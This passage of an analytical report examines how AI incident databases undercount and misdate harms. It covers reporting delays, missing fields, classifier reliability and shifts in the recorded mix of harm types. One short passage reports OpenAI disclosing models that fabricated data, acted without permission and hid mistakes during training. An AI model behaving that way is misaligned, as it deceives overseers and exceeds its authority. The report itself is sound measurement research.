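| 2021 | 1 | 2 |
| 2022 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 1 | 3 |
| 2024 | 10 | 4 |
| 2025 | 33 | 41 |
| 2026 | 62 | 91 |
| No date | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 109 | 148 |

Of the 144 dated incidents in the May–July list, 56 (39%) happened during those three months, 35 (24%) happened earlier in 2026, and 53 (37%) happened in a previous year. One of the late entries concerns Kimberlee Williams, whom police in Maryland arrested in June 2021, allegedly because of a facial recognition lead. Anyone who counted AIID's incidents for 2021 before May 2026 would have missed her case. Similarly, 45 of the 109 incidents (41%) in Atherton's February–April list happened during the three months it covers.

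Recent years therefore look emptier than they will later. An event has to come to light, a reporter has to write about it, and a contributor and an editor have to process the story, much as a new paper has to wait for indexing. On 31 December, an incident from January has had nearly a year to get through these steps, while one from mid-December has had two weeks. The recorded count for a year is then

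R = H × c × F

where c is now the share of harms that the database will eventually record, and F is the fraction of those records that it already holds. F starts well below 1 and rises as the year recedes. A chart of yearly totals compares an old year with a high F to a new year with a low one, which makes growth look slower than it was.

Late entry also varies by type of harm. These are six of the ten groups into which Atherton sorted the May–July incidents:

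| Group | Dated incidents | From before 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots and self-harm, delusions or violence | 11 | 9 |
| Errors in legal and other formal records | 19 | 11 |
| Scams and impersonation | 26 | 11 |
| Robotaxis, robots and other physical systems | 17 | 6 |
| Political influence | 25 | 7 |
| AI agents and cybersecurity | 11 | 1 |

Chatbot harms probably reach the databases late because they often become public through a police investigation or a lawsuit, months after the event. A programmer whose AI agent deletes a database can complain online the same day. The groups are small, and the editors' choice of what to research explains part of the difference. Even so, a chart of 2026 incidents drawn that summer would have shown too few chatbot harms relative to agent failures.

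### Three editions of the AI Index

The total for 2023 in Stanford's AI Index rose by 26 incidents, or 21%, between the 2024 and 2025 editions. In the 2024 edition's chapter *Responsible AI*, Reuel (2024) counted 123 incidents for 2023, up 32.3% on 2022. In the 2025 edition's chapter of the same name, Reuel (2025) reported 233 incidents for 2024, up 56.4% on 2023, which implies a 2023 total of 149. The 2024, 2025 and 2026 editions all take their yearly counts from AIID, so a switch of database can't explain the differences between them.

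| Edition | Previous year | Latest year | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2022: 93 (implied) | 2023: 123 | 32.3% |
| 2025 | 2023: 149 (implied) | 2024: 233 | 56.4% |
| 2026 | 2024: 233 | 2025: 362 | 55.4% |

A revision of that size can distort the trend. If AIID had recorded as many incidents for 2024 as for 2023, and at the same speed, the 2025 edition would have compared a first count of 123 for 2024 with a revised count of 149 for 2023 and shown a 17% fall.

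Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), the chapter in the latest edition, repeats the figure of 233 for 2024. It probably reused the old number, since AIID keeps updating its counts for past years, according to a footnote in the chapter. Late entries and removals might have cancelled out and left the count unchanged for a year, but that is unlikely, because AIID's editors added 14 more incidents dated 2024 between February and July 2026 alone.

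If so, the old number made the comparison fairer, because both 233 and 362 are first counts. If the 2024 total had grown by 21%, as the 2023 total did, it would have reached 282, and the rise to 362 would have been only 28%. It also means that the last two growth rates, 56% and 55%, aren't comparable, because the 56% is based on a first count for 2024 and a revised count for 2023. Measured by first counts alone (123, 233 and 362), growth slowed from 89% to 55%. This holds only if the AI Index copied AIID's data at about the same time each year, and the chapters do not give the dates.

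The figure for 2025 is already out of date. The 2026 chapter's chart of AIM data ends in January 2026, so the chapter probably uses a copy of AIID's data from about that time. Over the next six months, AIID's editors added 74 incidents dated 2025, which would bring the total for that year to about 436, a rise of 20%.

A republished count can leave out records added after it was copied. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) took its series from the AI Index in April 2025. A copy of the page archived in March 2026 still showed that version, with the next update due in May.

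### Correcting for delay

Insurers face the same problem, because accidents in one year produce claims for years afterwards. They usually correct for this with the chain-ladder method, which uses a table of how quickly claims from earlier years accumulated. Epidemiologists use similar tables for nowcasting, which means estimating how many people have recently fallen ill based on the cases reported so far.

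Suppose an incident database saved its totals at the end of each year:

| Year of event | End of that year | One year later | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 100 | 140 | 154 |
| 2024 | 150 | 210 | ? |
| 2025 | 200 | ? | ? |

In the year after each event year, the totals for 2023 and 2024 grew from a combined 250 to 350, a factor of 1.4. The 2023 total grew from 140 to 154 the following year, a factor of 1.1. If later totals grow at the same rates, the 2024 total will reach 210 × 1.1 = 231, and the 2025 total will reach 200 × 1.4 × 1.1 = 308. An uncorrected chart drawn at the end of 2025 would show 154, 210 and 200, a fall of 5% in the last year, while the corrected totals show a rise of a third.

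The method assumes that the editors work at a steady pace. If another editor had joined in 2025 and cleared the backlog, the database would have held 280 of that year's 308 incidents by December instead of 200. Multiplying 280 by the old factors would give an estimate of 431, which is 40% too high. If the editors had instead searched old news in 2025 and found 60 extra incidents from 2024, the 2024 total after one year would have been 270 instead of 210. The first factor would have risen from 1.4 to 1.64, and the estimate for 2025 from 308 to 361. The higher estimate would be right only if the editors made an equally productive search the next year.

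AIID added about 34 new identifiers a month from August to October 2025 and about 60 a month from August to mid-November 2026. Atherton's roundup for the first period covers 101 new identifiers, and the next three cover 108, 109 and 148. The numbering advanced by another 210 in the last period, according to the AI Incident Database's home page.

The increase from 109 to 148 incidents came mostly from older material. Incidents that happened within the three months covered rose from 45 to 56, including eight from the Kosovo search. Older incidents rose from 64 to 88, and four of the 148 had no date. A table of past delays that included these months would make AIID look slower than before, even though its editors were searching further back for incidents.

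*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* applies this kind of correction to AIID. It gives a mean reporting delay of 170 days for autonomous vehicle incidents. If such incidents happen evenly through the year, a count on 31 December would miss up to 47% of the year's total (170/365). The share missed is probably smaller, because a few very late reports can raise the mean a lot.

The researchers had only 75 autonomous-vehicle incidents spread over 128 months, and 57% of those months had none. With so few cases, a table of past delays is mostly noise, and one batch of old crashes could change it considerably. Even after also adjusting for use and media attention, they judged models like theirs inadequate for determining risk without a panel of experts to interpret the results.

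Even a perfect correction for delay would estimate only how many incidents the database will eventually hold. It removes F from the formula above but doesn't help estimate c, the share of harms that ever get recorded.

### Records without a date

Four of the 148 incidents in the May–July list have no event date, so a chart by year would omit them. One is a fatal crash into a Texas home whose driver reportedly said that a Tesla driver-assistance system was on. The editors could get the date of that crash from police or local reporters. Another concerns an apartment company that allegedly used RealPage software to set rents in San Diego, a practice that may have no single starting date.

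Four of the 148 incidents have no date, which is too few to distort a trend much, but some of the dates the editors entered may be rough guesses. Eighteen of the 144 dated incidents fall on the first day of a month, when about five would if the dates were spread evenly. Some of the 18 are surely exact, such as a robotaxi that blocked an ambulance after a shooting in Austin on 1 March 2026. Others probably mean "some time that month" or, for the two dated 1 January 2020, "some time that year". Such dates are precise enough for a chart by year but not for one by week.

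Occasionally the recorded incident date seems to be that of the news report rather than the event. AIID dates an incident involving fake images from Ireland's 2024 general election campaign to February 2025. It dates a four-year catfishing campaign against a Welsh teenager to July 2026, although under the editors' guide a continuing episode should take the date of its first documented harm. Such errors move incidents into later years and make the delay before entry look shorter than it was. Unlike blank fields, they are hard to find by searching the database because the date field is filled in.

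### Missing developers, countries and kinds of harm

Records lack a developer far more often than a date, and whether the developer is missing depends on the type of harm. The titles in the May–July list give a rough idea of the difference. Ten of the 11 chatbot titles name the product or its maker, usually ChatGPT. Only two of the 27 scam titles name the AI tool, and both tools are platforms that scam operations reportedly used. A woman who receives a call in her daughter's cloned voice cannot tell which company's software produced it. The developer field may include information that the title leaves out, but the reporter often won't know the developer either.

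A ranking of companies can count only incidents with a known developer, so it includes most chatbot harms and hardly any voice-cloning scams. Suppose a company's voice software is used in 60 scams in each of two years, and reporters identify it in 30 of them in the first year but only 20 in the second because scammers have become better at hiding which software they use. The company's count falls by a third, though the harm stays the same. If voice scams become more common across the industry, the share of incidents with a known developer will drop, and chatbot companies will appear to cause a growing share of the incidents that remain in the ranking.

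Some fields are missing from a whole database. Agarwal and Nene compared AIID with AIAAIC and found six fields in common: identifier, title, description, date, deployer and developer. The rest differed:

| Field | AIID | AIAAIC |
|---|---|---|
| People harmed or nearly harmed | Yes | No |
| Submitter of the report | Yes | No |
| Country | No | Yes |
| Sector | No | Yes |
| Technology | No | Yes |

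Because AIID had no country field, they looked at which companies had deployed the systems and concluded that most incidents involved systems from American developers. A developer's country is weak evidence of where people were harmed. For example, AIID links ChatGPT, an American system, to the planning of a stabbing at a school in Pirkkala, Finland. If American chatbots spread through Europe, the added incidents would count as American in a chart by developer's country but as European in a chart by victim's country.

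Information can also be recorded in a form that is hard to count. Richards and colleagues point out that AIID's labels for harmed parties don't come from a fixed list. Submitters choose them after reading the articles. If one person writes "students" and another writes "minors" or "female classmates", an analyst who searches for "students" will find only some of the incidents at schools. The count for a group could therefore change when different people submit incidents, even if harm to that group hasn't changed.

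Mengesha and colleagues list problems with raw counts, one of which is treating missing data as an absence of harm. A simple precaution is to plot incidents with an empty field as a separate line. If that line rises while a company's line falls, the company's apparent improvement may not be real.

### How the MIT tracker fills in the gaps

Filling in harm types by hand takes more time than AIID's editors have. The MIT AI Incident Tracker, the language-model tool behind Booth's breakdown by type of harm, classifies each AIID incident in five ways:

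- how severe the harm was, with a separate rating for each of ten types of harm
- which level of risk it falls under in the EU's AI Act
- what caused it, including whether it was intentional
- which of seven broad domains of risk it belongs to
- which of 24 narrower subdomains it belongs to

The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a first comparison of the tracker's method with human judgement. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research each classified the same ten incidents using only the news reports. They then discussed their disagreements and agreed on one answer for each classification. The researchers compared the answers of eight language models with these agreed answers.

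The reviewers often disagreed. For ordered ratings, the researchers measured agreement with a score that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance, and that penalises larger disagreements more. The two reviewers scored 0.31 for severity of harm and 0.56 for the AI Act's risk levels. A trend in "severe" incidents therefore depends heavily on who rates them. The researchers suggest that the reviewers disagreed partly because news reports were incomplete and the categories required so much judgement.

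Several models did as well as the reviewers on severity, cause and domain. They did much worse on the AI Act, where four of the eight scored below zero, meaning they agreed with the reviewers less than chance would predict. The researchers asked one of the models, Claude Opus 4.6, to read the reasoning behind the wrong answers and suggest clarifications to the instructions. After these were added, Opus 4.6 matched or beat the human level of agreement on all five classifications.

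That result is encouraging but weak. The researchers tested the instructions on the same ten incidents they had used to improve them, though they plan to hold back other incidents for future checks. The sample is also so small that a model picking the right domain for eight of ten incidents could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 44% to 97%.

The human standard was also easier to reach than it sounds, because the researchers compared the reviewers with each other but compared the model with the answers the reviewers had settled on together. If two reviewers are each right 80% of the time and make different mistakes, they will agree on only about 64% of incidents. A model that is right 70% of the time would exceed that figure, even though it is less accurate than either reviewer.

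Classification errors matter most for rare categories. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* reports that the proportion of incidents at the AI Act's "unacceptable" level has grown every year since 2022, reaching 4% in 2025. In a year with 362 incidents, that is about 14. If the model wrongly gave this label to 2% of the other incidents, about seven of the 14 would be false. The error rate may also differ between years, because it may depend on the kind of incident, and the mix of kinds has changed. The tracker also reports that systems for generating video, voices or images now account for around half of reported incidents. That trend is probably more reliable, since news reports usually make clear whether a video or voice was involved.

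The MIT team plans to reclassify all of AIID's reports with a new model and the revised instructions. This avoids a break between how old and new incidents are classified. But it could also change the tracker's past trends, so charts made before and after the update may differ even if AIID's records have not changed. Researchers who publish a trend from the tracker should state which version they used. The public-health study of AIID also relied on the tracker's classifications, so errors in them could affect its results.

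### What a filled field cannot recover

A better classifier can't supply facts that the news reports lack. When a bibliographic database lists no references for a paper, researchers can find them in the paper itself. The original document for a voice-cloning scam is usually a news story, and if the victim never learned which software the scammer used, the developer field will stay empty. Police files or the software company's logs might identify the software, but the public rarely sees them.

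Reclassification also works only on incidents that somebody has entered. A language model can now use the reports about Kimberlee Williams's arrest to classify it as discrimination or system failure. But before an editor added the case in 2026, even a perfect model reclassifying every AIID record would have left her out of the count for 2021. The same is true of anyone else police wrongly arrested that year because of a facial recognition match, if no reporter covered the arrest or no contributor has yet submitted the story.

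## Which kinds of harm are missed most

A wrongful arrest like Kimberlee Williams's has a date, a police file and a person who knows that something went wrong. Many harms from AI have none of these, so the databases probably don't record every kind equally well. These differences matter for trends, because a shift towards poorly recorded harms lowers the overall recorded share even if collection methods stay the same. But they are hard to measure, and most of the evidence for them is indirect.

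### Which incidents reach a database

Mengesha and colleagues sort incidents by how likely they are to reach a public database. The most likely are sudden, dramatic and new, clearly involve AI, and happen to an identifiable English speaker who has the means to complain and does so. Incidents are also more likely to reach one if the industry is regulated or the technology is fashionable. A fatal self-driving car crash that a regulator investigates has nearly all of these features.

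Incidents with a moderate chance of reaching a database are noticed and documented, but they are hard to connect with AI or somebody would rather keep them quiet. The researchers' examples include algorithmic bias cases that victims take to court and terrorism cases that governments suppress for national security. Williams's arrest probably belongs here, since it took about five years to reach AIID.

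The incidents least likely to be recorded are slow and subtle, and they slightly harm many people who are poor or live far from any newsroom. One example is a credit-scoring model that lowers the scores of everyone in certain postcodes. In the researchers' account, no applicant can afford to pursue a claim, no journalist writes about the model, and the lender eventually replaces it before anyone identifies the pattern.

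Small advantages compound because an incident has to pass all six filters, from detection to scope, to be recorded. If robotaxi crashes passed each filter 90% of the time and biased credit scores 60% of the time, a database would record 53% of the crashes and only 5% of the credit cases.

That arithmetic is a good reason to expect unequal shares, but it doesn't show how unequal they are. Mengesha and colleagues drew up their list from earlier research and from how news and databases work, not by comparing recorded incidents with unrecorded ones. The features also tend to occur together, so nobody can say how much each one contributes. A fatal crash, for example, is sudden, visible and subject to regulation.

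A kind of harm can also be prominent in a database and still go mostly unrecorded. Scams using synthetic media were the largest group in AIID's additions from February to April 2026, yet Mengesha and colleagues concluded that the data could not show whether deepfake scams were becoming more or less dangerous. Attackers don't disclose their attacks, and failed attacks go unreported.

### Harms without an event

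Some harms never produce anything a database could list. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* that AIID and AIAAIC both define an incident as a single event, and that AIAAIC also requires it to be sudden. The researchers analysed 499 incidents from these two databases involving AI that generates text, images, audio or video. They left out AIM because software compiles it and its definition of an incident is broader.

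Each incident was assigned up to two harms and as many causes as applied. Malicious use was a cause in 198 incidents (40%), and problems with how developers collected or used data were a cause in 86. Only three incidents involved the resources that AI consumes, and environmental harms were too rare to include in the study's chart of causes.

Generative AI may affect the environment more than this suggests, because a contribution to global warming has no date or identifiable victim, and people can measure it only over months or years. Li and colleagues say the same of the loss of critical thinking and the falling value of human creativity. A database can list an image generator's copy of an artist's painting, but not the gradual loss of work for artists in general. The researchers chose not to guess which recorded incidents were early signs of such losses.

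The gap may affect one of the study's main findings, that most incidents harmed people who weren't using the system, such as the subjects of deepfakes. Li and colleagues note that slow harms such as addiction, isolation and weaker critical thinking may fall largely on users. If databases recorded those harms as readily as deepfakes, users might make up a much larger share of victims.

The study of incidents involving children, *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, has the same difficulty, though it draws on different sources. Of its 1,331 incidents, 1,143 came from AIM, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from AIID. Where the reports allowed, the researchers recorded one harm to an individual child and one to society for each incident. Sexualised depictions (316) and sexual exploitation (131) accounted for a third of the incidents. Only two incidents involved environmental harm, and the researchers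 found none involving several slow harms on their list, such as desensitisation and the erosion of trust in public information.

A zero can mislead, though. The category "anxiety / distress" was empty too, but the list also contained "emotional distress", which had 36 incidents.

Each incident is assigned only one individual harm, so a slow harm can also go unrecorded when a more sudden one made the case public. One of the study's cases is a 14-year-old who formed a close relationship with a chatbot over several months and then died by suicide. The researchers recorded the harm as loss of life, and his attachment to the chatbot appears only as part of the cause. A teenager with the same attachment who came to no sudden harm would probably not be in the data.

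Some slow harms reach the databases. Addiction or compulsive use was recorded in 79 incidents, more than self-harm (69). The study's sources included lawsuits and regulators' actions, which can provide the date and named victim that addiction itself lacks. If these cases became public that way, their number may depend more on how often lawsuits are filed than on how many children are addicted.

The researchers can't check this because they didn't record how each incident came to light. They didn't record the country either. A journalist, litigant, regulator or platform reported each of the 1,331 incidents, so none comes from a child's own account.

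Whether a database misses a slow harm depends on what it is meant to count. AIID's editors are right, under their own rules, to leave out the gradual loss of artists' work, because it isn't an event. Leaving it out doesn't lower the recorded share, which covers only harms within the database's scope. But each loan wrongly refused because of a biased credit score is an event, and it is missing because nobody connected it with AI. A chart of incidents therefore understates both harms. Better reporting could add the refused loans, but the artists' losses can't be included unless the database changes its scope.

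### What only the company knows

Other harms and near misses are sudden and specific but happen where outsiders can't see them. Li and colleagues suspect that the databases contain too few problems from the design and testing of AI systems, partly because companies have little incentive to publish them. They also suspect that workers and students who use AI without permission hide it. In MIT's tracker, no more than a few percent of AIID's incidents in any year happened before the system's release, which is consistent with the first suspicion.

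That could change if companies publish more. On 16 September 2026, OpenAI released six reports of models misbehaving during training or evaluation, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. The models had fabricated data, taken actions without permission and tried to conceal mistakes. OpenAI also promised to disclose such cases more systematically. If it does, and if databases accept the reports, the number of recorded incidents during development will rise even if models misbehave no more often than before.

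Companies have rarely reported their own incidents. *Whose Risks Count?* compares incidents from AIID, AIAAIC and AIM with companies' filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which requires registered companies to tell investors about important risks. The researchers found 9,001 incidents since 2016. For 1,901 of them, a company involved had filed reports both before and after the incident. The company had reported the incident in only 33 of these cases (1.7%).

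The researchers also checked whether the filings mentioned the general type of risk, which is a much easier standard to meet. Coverage varied by type. In November 2024, for example, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%. Filings by Google's parent company, Alphabet, mentioned the first type of risk but not the second.

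The same contrast appears across the whole sample. "System failures" are errors, malfunctions and security weaknesses, while "social system harms" are damage to public information, democratic processes or the distribution of power.

| | Incidents in the databases | Type of risk disclosed in filings |
|---|---|---|
| System failures, 2016–2019 | 92 | 36 (39%) |
| System failures, 2024–2026 | 378 | 307 (81%) |
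| Social system harms, before 2024 | 99 | 1 (1%) |
| Social system harms, since 2024 | 70 | 3 (4%) |

If an analyst counted only the incidents for which companies had disclosed the type of risk, system failures would seem to have grown 8.5-fold between the two periods, whereas the databases show 4.1-fold growth. The analyst would also find almost no social system harms in either period. These disclosures are a measured example of a record whose coverage differs by type of harm and changes over time. All 36 system failures disclosed in 2016–2019 involved Tesla, so the 8.5-fold growth is measured from a baseline set by one company's reporting.

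The comparison measures gaps in company filings. Every incident in it came from an incident database, so it can't show which harms those databases miss. The databases do contain some diffuse harms, including the loss of traffic to Turkish news sites.

The study also does not establish that news-based databases favour large firms. Five companies (Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft) account for 76% of the 1,901 incidents, which could reflect such a bias. But large firms also have more users and could cause more harm for that reason alone. To separate the two explanations, an analyst would need the number of incidents per user at both small and large companies. The sample also leaves out private companies such as OpenAI, which the researchers linked to more incidents than any SEC-registered company except Alphabet.

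### Language and country

The clearest evidence that AIID covers some countries less completely than others is Atherton's search of the Southeastern European press, in which he found incidents that AIID had missed for years. We can't estimate from this search how many incidents AIID lacks from countries he hasn't searched.

Newspapers in different countries also focus on different dangers. For *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected English-language articles about AI from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used a language model to find the negative effects in each article and sort them into the seven domains of the MIT taxonomy. The table gives the share of articles covering each of four domains. Rows can total more than 100% because one article can cover several domains.

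| Country | Socioeconomic and environmental | Malicious use | Discrimination and toxic content | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 44.6% | 32.5% | 24.2% | 18.9% |
| United States | 37.3% | 31.1% | 20.2% | 19.5% |
| United Kingdom | 36.8% | 38.0% | 21.2% | 18.4% |
| Australia | 34.5% | 38.6% | 20.5% | 21.9% |
| India | 28.9% | 34.5% | 15.5% | 16.4% |
| Israel | 25.1% | 34.9% | 25.9% | 15.4% |

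If a database began to draw more on Indian newspapers and less on South African ones, it would probably record a smaller proportion of socioeconomic harms, even if nothing had changed in either country. The effect would be limited, because the largest gap in the table is less than a factor of two. How much AI news a database collects from each country could easily matter more than what that news emphasises.

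Newspapers within one country can differ nearly as much. In the United States, socioeconomic and environmental risks appeared in 25.7% of articles from right-wing outlets and 40.2% of those from centre-right ones. Discrimination and toxic content appeared in 36.1% of articles from right-wing outlets and 24.9% of those from left-wing ones, but the complaints often differed. Right-wing outlets objected to Gemini's pictures of America's founding fathers as people of colour, while left-wing outlets covered mortgage algorithms that discriminated against applicants of colour.

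The study can't measure the language gap because it left out the Hindi, Hebrew and Afrikaans press. The researchers could read only 31,252 of the 178,172 articles they identified, mainly because of paywalls and dead links.

Newspapers seem to pay more attention to economic harms than one would guess from the incident databases. In *Whose Risks Count?*, harms involving employment, the concentration of power and the devaluation of human work make up roughly one incident in eight, judging from the study's published figures. The comparison is loose, because the study assigns each incident only one type and its sample covers only companies that file with the SEC. Part of the difference probably comes from forecasts. An article about jobs that AI might eliminate doesn't add an incident to AIID if it describes nobody who has lost one.

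Environmental harms seem to be missed earlier, before a database could capture them. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a companion study of 27 countries, separated environmental risks from other risks to society. Of the six categories, environmental risks received the least news coverage, less even than human extinction and similar catastrophes. A database that relies on news would therefore list few environmental harms, even if its scope included them and its editors read every article.

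### How the recorded mix has shifted

The kinds of harm in the databases have changed considerably. The OECD found 14 themes in AIM. Some account for a growing share of coverage, some for a shrinking share, and others come and go.

A theme's share of incidents can fall even as its count rises. Suppose AIM logs 200 incidents a month, 40 of them about privacy, and a year later logs 400 a month, 60 of them about privacy. Privacy incidents have risen by half, but their share has fallen from 20% to 15% because other themes grew faster.

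Themes that come and go are harder to interpret. The harm itself may come in bursts, as deepfakes of politicians do around elections, or it may be steady while newspapers report it only after a scandal.

According to MIT's tracker, fraud, scams and targeted manipulation made up a larger share of AIID incidents every year between 2021 and 2025, while the share caused by systems that weren't capable or robust enough declined. The share of harms that somebody caused intentionally also rose every year.

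The most direct explanation is that the harms changed. AI systems may make fewer serious mistakes than they did in 2021, and criminals may have become better at using these systems.

Wider deployment could produce the same shift even if each use stays as dangerous as before. If ten times as many people have access to voice cloning and the same small fraction of them are scammers, there will be about ten times as many scammers who can clone voices. Harm from system mistakes will then be a smaller share of the total, even if the amount stays the same.

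Changes in news interest could also change the mix of recorded harms. If reporters have lost interest in chatbots that invent court cases but still cover elderly couples who lose their savings to someone impersonating their grandson, the database will show fewer chatbot errors relative to scams even if the real proportions have stayed the same.

Editors' choices also affect which harms are recorded. For example, Atherton's search in Southeastern Europe raised the proportion of fraud among recorded incidents from 2023 and 2024 after those years had ended.

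Some of the growth in malicious use is probably real. If the true number of incidents had stayed flat since 2022, the eightfold increase TIME reported would mean that the share AIID records had grown eightfold, which is possible only if AIID was recording 12.5% or less at the start. A share that low is plausible for scams, but such rapid growth in reporting would be remarkable, and convincing voice and video generators became much easier to obtain in those years. The decline in robustness failures is more doubtful because only their proportion fell. If they went from 30% of AIID's 233 incidents for 2024 to 22% of its 362 for 2025, their number would still have risen from about 70 to 80.

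### Why the gaps are easier to measure for papers

Bibliographic databases also have gaps that depend on document type, but researchers can measure them because a record with a blank address still lists the document's type. A harm that nobody entered in AIID has no record, so the database doesn't show its type either. Analysts can list the features that probably kept such harms out, as Mengesha and colleagues did, but they can't count the harms from the database.

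Large gaps in either kind of database can be accurate, because many news items never had an author address and many slow harms never had a date. For papers, researchers can check whether the database left something out by reading the originals. For the postcode-based credit scores, the closest equivalent is the lender's own file of rejected applications, which outsiders can rarely see.

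## Whether the recorded share of harms has risen or fallen

For a few kinds of harm, people outside the incident databases also keep records. The US road-safety agency collects reports of driverless-car crashes, a French lawyer lists court decisions about invented citations, and the FBI counts complaints of investment fraud. Dividing a database's entries by one of these counts for each year is the most direct test of whether the recorded share is changing. The results are rough and differ in direction, perhaps unsurprisingly, since there are reasonable arguments for a rising share, a falling share and a steady one.

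### Arguments for a rise, a fall and no change

One reason to think the recorded share has risen is that AI harms now get more attention. Atherton told Booth that closer media scrutiny explains part of the growth in AIID's count. Reporters who have covered one suicide linked to a chatbot know what to ask after the next, and lawyers who have won a facial recognition case look for others. AIID's editors have also been adding incidents faster, partly by searching countries they used to miss. These changes would raise the count even if the number of harms stayed the same.

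But the extra effort raises the recorded share of harms only if the number recorded grows faster than the total number.

The argument for a falling share is that harms can increase faster than news coverage of them. Booth cites an estimate that Grok, the chatbot made by xAI, was producing 6,700 sexualised images an hour in early 2026. At that rate, it would have produced more images in 15 minutes than AIID then had incidents of every kind. Newsrooms can't expand at that pace, and editors have little reason to print a fiftieth story about the same failure. Atherton warned against letting present harms become "part of the background noise".

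If each image counts as a harm, the Grok example shows that the recorded share collapsed that month. But AIID's rules on repeated harms might allow the whole episode to count as one incident, which the database could have recorded fully with a single entry. New kinds of AI failure also keep appearing, and each gives reporters a first case to write about.

Mengesha and colleagues are more hopeful about trends, because they expect stable biases to cancel out when comparing two periods. The recorded share doesn't have to be perfectly constant for the comparison to get the direction right. If harms triple while the recorded share falls by a fifth, the count still rises 2.4-fold. They also advise against classifying a trend unless the change is at least as large as the uncertainty around it.

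Their argument is weakest for small changes. For example, if harms rise by 20% and the recorded share falls by a fifth, the recorded count drops by 4%. The argument also requires the databases to keep collecting in the same way, which neither AIID nor AIM has done.

### Incidents per use in the insurance study

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* compares incidents with use by building an index of each, both starting at 1 in 2023. The incident index combines AIID's incidents involving generative AI, lawsuits over such systems, and figures that OpenAI and Anthropic publish about their enforcement, such as banned accounts. The usage index combines the number of people using ChatGPT and Gemini, daily ChatGPT messages, the volume of text and other data that models process, and business spending on access to models, which is counted twice.

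By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.77 and the usage index 19.26, so incidents per unit of use had fallen to 19.6% of their 2023 level. The study presents this as a sign that AI is becoming more reliable per use, though it calls the finding "directional but not definitive".

The same appendix gives a reason to doubt part of that fall. It suspects that AIID is missing a growing share of incidents as AI failures become routine. In the notation used earlier, recorded incidents per unit of use are

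R / E = h × c,

where h is the true harm per unit of use and c is the recorded share. A fall in c lowers the result just as a fall in h does. If the suspicion is right, some of the apparent improvement in safety is really a decline in recording.

AIID's series shows how much a change in the recorded share could affect the apparent trend. The study's comparison with business spending suggests that AIID's generative-AI incidents grew about 2.2-fold between 2023 and 2025. Recorded incidents relative to the usage index fell to about 11% of their starting level. True incidents per use fell by 89% if AIID's recorded share stayed the same, by 77% if the share halved, and not at all if the share dropped to 11% of what it was.

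These figures can't show which of the three happened. The fall in incidents per use doesn't prove that underreporting grew either, because AI may have become safer. The study does not measure the share of harms that AIID records, and presents only a suspicion that underreporting outweighs the effect of greater attention.

The index also falls less when AIID is left out, to 30.9% instead of 19.6%. This could be because AIID is missing more each year, or because the other series are growing for reasons unrelated to the number of harms. For example, a company that improves its detection software bans more accounts, even if its users behave no worse. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's enforcement figures grew 5.1-fold and ChatGPT messages 5.8-fold, so on that comparison incidents per message fell by only about 12%.

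The analysts tested their result by removing one or two series at a time, and incidents per use fell in 44 of 45 versions. This shows that no single source produced the fall, but it can't rule out a flaw that several sources share, such as journalists and lawyers both losing interest in familiar failures.

The study describes the incident index as a simple average of four series, each set to 1 in 2023, but its reported values don't fit that description. Removing AIID raises the 2025 value from 3.77 to 5.94, which could happen in a simple average only if AIID's own value were negative. The cause is probably missing data, because the companies published few of these figures for 2023. When the analysts removed both AIID and the lawsuits, the index jumped to 145.8, which they attribute entirely to those gaps. The 3.77-fold growth is therefore less precise than its two decimal places imply.

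The lead author, Cristian Trout, works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which produced the analysis and has an interest in a market for AI insurance. A fall in incidents per use would help persuade insurers that AI is insurable, and growing gaps in public databases would support the study's proposal that insurers build a shared database. Neither point makes the numbers wrong, and the appendix discusses their weaknesses openly. Sean McGregor, an AIID editor, co-authored both this study and the paper by Mengesha and colleagues that relies on biases being stable, though the insurance study states that its authors don't necessarily endorse every claim.

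### Chatbots and self-harm

The earlier estimate by Mengesha and colleagues was that Americans seeking a chatbot's support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm had 2.4 million conversations with a bad response in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. AIID had 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The recorded share therefore appears to have risen 3.6-fold, from 0.8 to 3 entries per million such conversations.

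To make the estimate, the researchers started with OpenAI's report that about 0.15% of its users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They applied that rate to all chatbot users in the United States, which they put at 34 million a week in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. They then multiplied by the fraction of responses that were bad, which was 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

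Those fractions came from OpenAI's figures for "challenging" conversations, so applying them to all conversations on the subject probably overestimates the number of bad ones. On these assumptions, the weekly number of bad conversations was about the same in December 2025 (243 million × 0.15% × 8%, or about 29,000) as in January 2024 (34 million × 0.15% × 60%, or about 31,000). The yearly total was still higher in 2025 because use grew quickly for seven months before the models improved.

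The paper prints the fraction for the change in harm per conversation upside down, as 3/1.7. Bad conversations grew 1.7-fold while all such conversations grew threefold, so harm per conversation changed by a factor of 1.7/3, or about 0.57.

The rise in the recorded share is much less certain, because the estimate counts conversations, while AIID mostly lists tragedies. One troubled user may have dozens of conversations, and a bad response that the user ignores leaves reporters with nothing to report. The ratio would track the recorded share only if the same fraction of bad conversations ended in tragedy each year.

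Composite entries make the comparison less reliable. If an analyst counts the instances of harm described instead of the entries, AIID's recorded share rose at least 3,000-fold, almost entirely because of the two composite entries mentioned earlier. The comparison is also partly circular, because one of those entries was based on the same OpenAI announcement that the researchers used to build their estimate.

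The 1.8-fold rise calculated earlier from individual cases alone is more believable but is still weak evidence. It may be too low, because AIID's editors have since added more chatbot cases from before 2026.

### What an outside count can show

Using an outside count brings its own difficulty. If the outside count catches a fraction o of all harms, then

database entries / outside count = (H × c) / (H × o) = c / o.

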